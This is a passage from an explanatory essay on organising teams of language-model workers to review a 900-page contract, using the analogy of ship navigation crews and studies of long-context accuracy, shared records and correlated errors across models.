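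Models often use a long text less well than a short one. *PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions whose answers depended on facts scattered through texts of 7,000 to 896,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell from 78 percent on the shortest texts to 62.5 percent on the longest when it answered directly, but only from 82 to 79 percent at its highest reasoning setting. A small Qwen model's accuracy fell from 76 to 34 percent, though the longest texts exceeded its normal context window.

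Finding a problem that nobody has asked about may be harder. Sante, Lima and colleagues (2026), in *ContraVis*, planted five contradictions in each of four contracts. A model working from the text alone found three in each of the two shorter contracts (15 and 31 pages) but only one in each of the two longer ones (47 and 55 pages). Four contracts are too few to establish a trend, but they would all fit easily into a modern context window, so lack of room can't explain the misses.

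Splitting the contract is therefore worth trying, especially with small, cheap models. But it also causes the problem with page 12, because cutting a document into pieces breaks the links between distant passages, as *Indexing Long Documents for LLM-Based Analysis* (2026) points out.

### A lasting record of facts everyone needs

The contract team could keep a shared record, much as an airline crew posts a speed card. The record could include entries such as "Delivery: the buyer's written acceptance, page 12". Worker 24 could identify the problem in the payment clause if it had that entry in its context window.

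A short record is also much cheaper than having the workers write to one another:

| What each worker reads besides its own pages | Tokens per worker | Tokens for all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of the contract | 580,000 | 17,400,000 |
| A 1,000-token note from each of the other 29 | 29,000 | 870,000 |
| One 2,000-token record | 2,000 | 60,000 |

Thirty pages come to about 20,000 tokens, so with the notes a worker would read more from its colleagues than from the contract. The token count for the notes also rises quickly as the team grows. With 60 workers the notes would take 3.5 million, four times as many, while the record would take 120,000.

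The table doesn't include the tokens needed to write the record. Nobody knows which definitions matter until somebody has read the contract, so the workers would have to go through it twice. On the first pass, they would send their definitions and general rules to an editor, which could be another model. On the second, they would check their pages using the finished record. The second pass adds 600,000 tokens, ten times as many as distributing the record takes.

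At 50 tokens an entry, the record has room for about 40 facts, and a long contract may define many more terms than that. The editor can leave out terms that appear only in the pages of the worker that read their definitions, and terms that mean what any reader would expect. The editor should also leave out opinions about whether a clause is acceptable, since workers that read one another's conclusions too early may simply adopt them. "Delivery" belongs in the record because it has an unusual meaning in this contract and another worker's pages depend on it. It is also easy to overlook because it looks like an ordinary word.

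Any worker should be able to challenge an entry by quoting the page, but only the editor should change it. Otherwise two workers could keep overwriting each other's changes. The editor would mark the entry as contested, reread page 12, and tell every worker that had relied on the old version to recheck its clauses.

Wedel (2025), in *Contextual Memory Intelligence*, draws on Hutchins to propose records that work much like this. Each item would have a source, a scope and a state, such as stable, outdated or contested. The system would keep the reasons for decisions and the rejected alternatives, and people would review and repair it. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes a wiki for people and agents that records who took each action, which would help an editor find a careless worker's other entries.

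Wedel's design is an untested proposal, and the case for this record still rests mostly on inference. The shared store that helped models with household tasks held recordings of past work rather than facts about the current job.

### A form of answer in which errors show

When a navigator plots three lines of position, a bad bearing shows up because the lines don't meet at a point. The contract team could get a similar effect by having workers fill in a form for every obligation, recording who must do what, by when, and on which page the contract defines each capitalised term. Worker 24 would have no page to enter for Delivery, and the editor would see from the blank that something was missing. A model might invent a page number to complete the form, but an ordinary program could check whether the term appears on that page. The form would make answers longer, and some blanks will be harmless.

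This form is an inference from the chart, but researchers have tested another kind of answer that exposes errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked models separately about a claim and its opposite, for instance that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so this check needs no answer key. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, the method exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that two models had both accepted.

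In the remaining errors, the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so their answers were as consistent as correct ones. Worker 24 would make this kind of mistake. Without page 12, it would agree that the 30 days start when the goods arrive and deny that they start when the buyer signs. The method that Gorbett and colleagues tested would therefore probably miss the error in this contract. The form with page numbers might catch it, but that form is untested.

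### Items with their meaning and source

A worker that reports "payment term: 30 days" is like the sailors who read digits off a scale. The number is correct, but nobody further along can tell that it depends on a definition the worker hasn't seen. The worker could instead report that the buyer pays within 30 days of Delivery, on page 700, and that pages 691 to 720 do not define Delivery, so that whoever reads the report knows to look up the definition.

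If each worker reports 20 clauses and the fuller version takes 40 more tokens, the team produces only 24,000 extra tokens. A less obvious drawback is bias. Seifert and Hutchins warned that knowing how the team will use a reading may influence how a sailor sees it. Similarly, a worker told that the firm suspects the payment terms may find fault with a harmless clause. To reduce this risk, the firm could ask what every clause means without saying which answer it expects.

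Some designs already include some of this. *Indexing Long Documents for LLM-Based Analysis* describes an index that links each subject to passages in the source, and *SPD-RAG* mentions an earlier system with a structured format for what the reader of one portion passes on. These designs show that attaching sources is practical, but a comparison of error rates with and without sources would be stronger evidence for doing it.

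### A checker outside the work

The evaluator on some Navy ships does none of the calculations and compares the team's result with the view outside. For the contract, the outside view could be the two-page summary of terms that the firms agreed before their lawyers started drafting. If payment is due 30 days after the goods arrive under the summary, a checker that reads it alongside the workers' reports could see that the contract sets a different term, without reading 900 pages. The checker could see this only if worker 24 has mentioned Delivery. If worker 24 wrote just "30 days", the report and the summary would seem to agree.

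On a ship, using a skilled crew member as an evaluator leaves one fewer to do the work, and the evaluator tends to find errors late. A firm can start another copy of a model whenever it likes, so losing a worker matters much less. Finding errors late is still a problem, because several workers may have to redo their pages.

Li and colleagues built a system that tests part of this idea. Its lead agent never sees the document. It sends a question to many workers, each with its own short portion, and workers that find nothing relevant return a brief reply to that effect. With the contract, the lead might send a question about when the buyer must pay, and worker 24 would reply that payment is due 30 days after Delivery. In the next round, the lead could send a question about how the contract defines Delivery, and worker 1 would return the definition, so two rounds would be enough to connect pages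 12 and 700.

With a small Qwen model as the lead, this arrangement averaged 86.8 percent across all text lengths, compared with 80.5 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro reading everything at its highest setting. Li and colleagues had trained their lead on the same kind of question, so the organisation may not explain the whole difference. On a second set of questions, their system beat every other method only on long documents.

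The researchers' lead agent also does most of the reasoning, unlike an evaluator. They gave it the question, whereas someone checking a contract has to think to ask when payment is due. The readers also have to reread all 600,000 tokens in every round, although the system can reuse much of the earlier computation.

### A chosen view of other people's work

Being able to see and hear colleagues helps sailors catch errors but also distracts them. A ship's layout largely fixes who can observe whom, but the designer of a team of models can choose what each one sees. For example, a model that reads only some pages of a document could receive the definitions of terms used in those pages and any clauses elsewhere that refer to them, but not the other models' opinions.

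Hutchins describes the aircraft's weight as a filter on the booklet of speed cards, because opening the booklet at one weight hides the speeds for all the others. A program could similarly search pages 691 to 720 for each term in the record and pass on only the matching entries. The record could then hold several hundred definitions, and each worker would have only a few to read.

Sante and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which a program links two paragraphs if one cites the other by section number or if their wording is similar. A model then examines each paragraph together with those linked to it. Across the four contracts, the model found 15 of the 20 planted contradictions, compared with 8 when it had only the text. It also flagged 13 other passages, compared with 6. The extra flags are probably worth it, since a lawyer can dismiss a false alarm in minutes and a missed contradiction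 could cost the firm its payment.

Even so, those links might miss the problem in this contract. The clause on page 700 uses the word "Delivery" without citing a section, and its wording may not resemble the definition closely enough to be linked. Linking every capitalised term to its definition would solve that, but this addition is untested. More generally, a designer who chooses what workers see has to guess in advance what will matter.

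### Shared knowledge, shared blind spots

Sailors take years to learn one another's jobs, whereas copies of a model start with the same knowledge, so any copy can check another's work without training. The copies are also likely to misread the same sentence in the same way.

Suppose three checkers each miss 10 percent of errors, independently of one another. All three miss the same error 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 0.1 percent. If instead a fifth of each checker's misses are common to all three, those shared misses alone make up 2 percent of all errors, and coincidental misses add only about 0.05 percentage points. In a contract with 200 errors, all three would miss about four, whereas independent checkers would probably catch every error between them. Adding a fourth copy that misses the same errors would hardly help.

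The invented figure of a fifth is not especially pessimistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula turns this into a number of independent votes:

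9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Human judges scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure. The comparison favours people because Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human judges.

Legal questions show the same pattern. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. The best single model answered 90.5 percent of the questions correctly. A vote among 15 models got only 84.3 percent right, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent.

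More recent models also share errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is over twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Voting cannot recover a correct answer that no model gave. Some of the 17 may not be real failures, however, because a faulty answer key would also make every model look wrong.

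Buying checkers from different developers sounds like a remedy, but the gain seems to be small. If two checkers each miss a share *p* of errors and their misses have correlation *r*, they both miss

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from their internal activity and found that choosing the pair from different families lowered *r* from 0.36 to 0.26. With *p* at 10 percent, the share that both miss would fall only from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. In their own data, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one way of reading the activity and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. Choosing the most accurate models doesn't ensure variety either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more errors.

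Crews have blind spots too, but probably smaller ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. Sailors who trained together may well share more errors than forecasters who never met. For both crews and models, a second source of evidence is likely to help more than another reader of the same page. The summary of terms is one such source. An ordinary text search is another, because it finds every use of "Delivery" without interpreting it.

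### Nothing overheard, and one wrong entry

An assistant in the Underground control room could learn of a delay by overhearing a call meant for a driver, but a model worker learns only what someone puts into its context window. Worker 1 may understand the definition on page 12 without knowing that page 700 depends on it, and no colleague will happen to see both pages. Letting workers ask questions therefore matters more for models than for people in one room. By asking, a worker can get a fact whose importance the designer didn't foresee, provided it realises that it needs to ask.

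The shared record makes up for some of this, but it can also spread errors. If the editor wrongly enters "Delivery: arrival of the goods, page 12", every worker that uses the term will make the same mistake, so their reports will agree even though they are wrong.

Workers can check an entry against the page it cites, as pilots can check a speed card by the weight printed on it. Rereading one page takes about 670 tokens, so if each of the 30 workers checked two entries, the team could cover all 40 with about 40,000 tokens. The firm would have to assign these checks, since Shekkizhar and colleagues saw no agent make one. A copy of the same model may also misread page 12 exactly as the editor did, so a person or a different model should check the entries that affect the most clauses. How well assigned checks would work can again only be inferred.

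### Better instruments instead of more agents

Hutchins's work doesn't necessarily support using a team of models at all. Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher (2026), in *Channels and Substrates*, think designers too often add AI to a job as a separate, independent agent. They take the ship's bridge as a reason to build the intelligence into instruments and representations that people already use.

For the contract, a program could print the definition beside every capitalised term, so that anyone reading page 700 would see what Delivery means. With five terms to a page and 50 tokens for each definition, this would add 225,000 tokens. That is more than the shared record would take but far less than exchanging notes would, and nobody would have to decide who needs which fact. A lawyer could use the same annotated pages as the model.

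Elmqvist and colleagues have used their framework to describe existing systems but have not yet shown that it leads to better new ones. Results from Sante and colleagues offer the framework some support, because the model found nearly twice as many contradictions when it had a better map of the contract, without any additional agents. Three lawyers who tried the system, which shows them the same map, all considered it useful but differed on whether they would adopt it.

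An instrument of this kind can connect only what its designer built it to recognise. If page 12 defined no terms but stated that no payment period runs while the buyer is inspecting the goods, the clause on page 700 would contain no capitalised word to look up. A reader would connect the two pages only if it looked for anything that might delay the payment.
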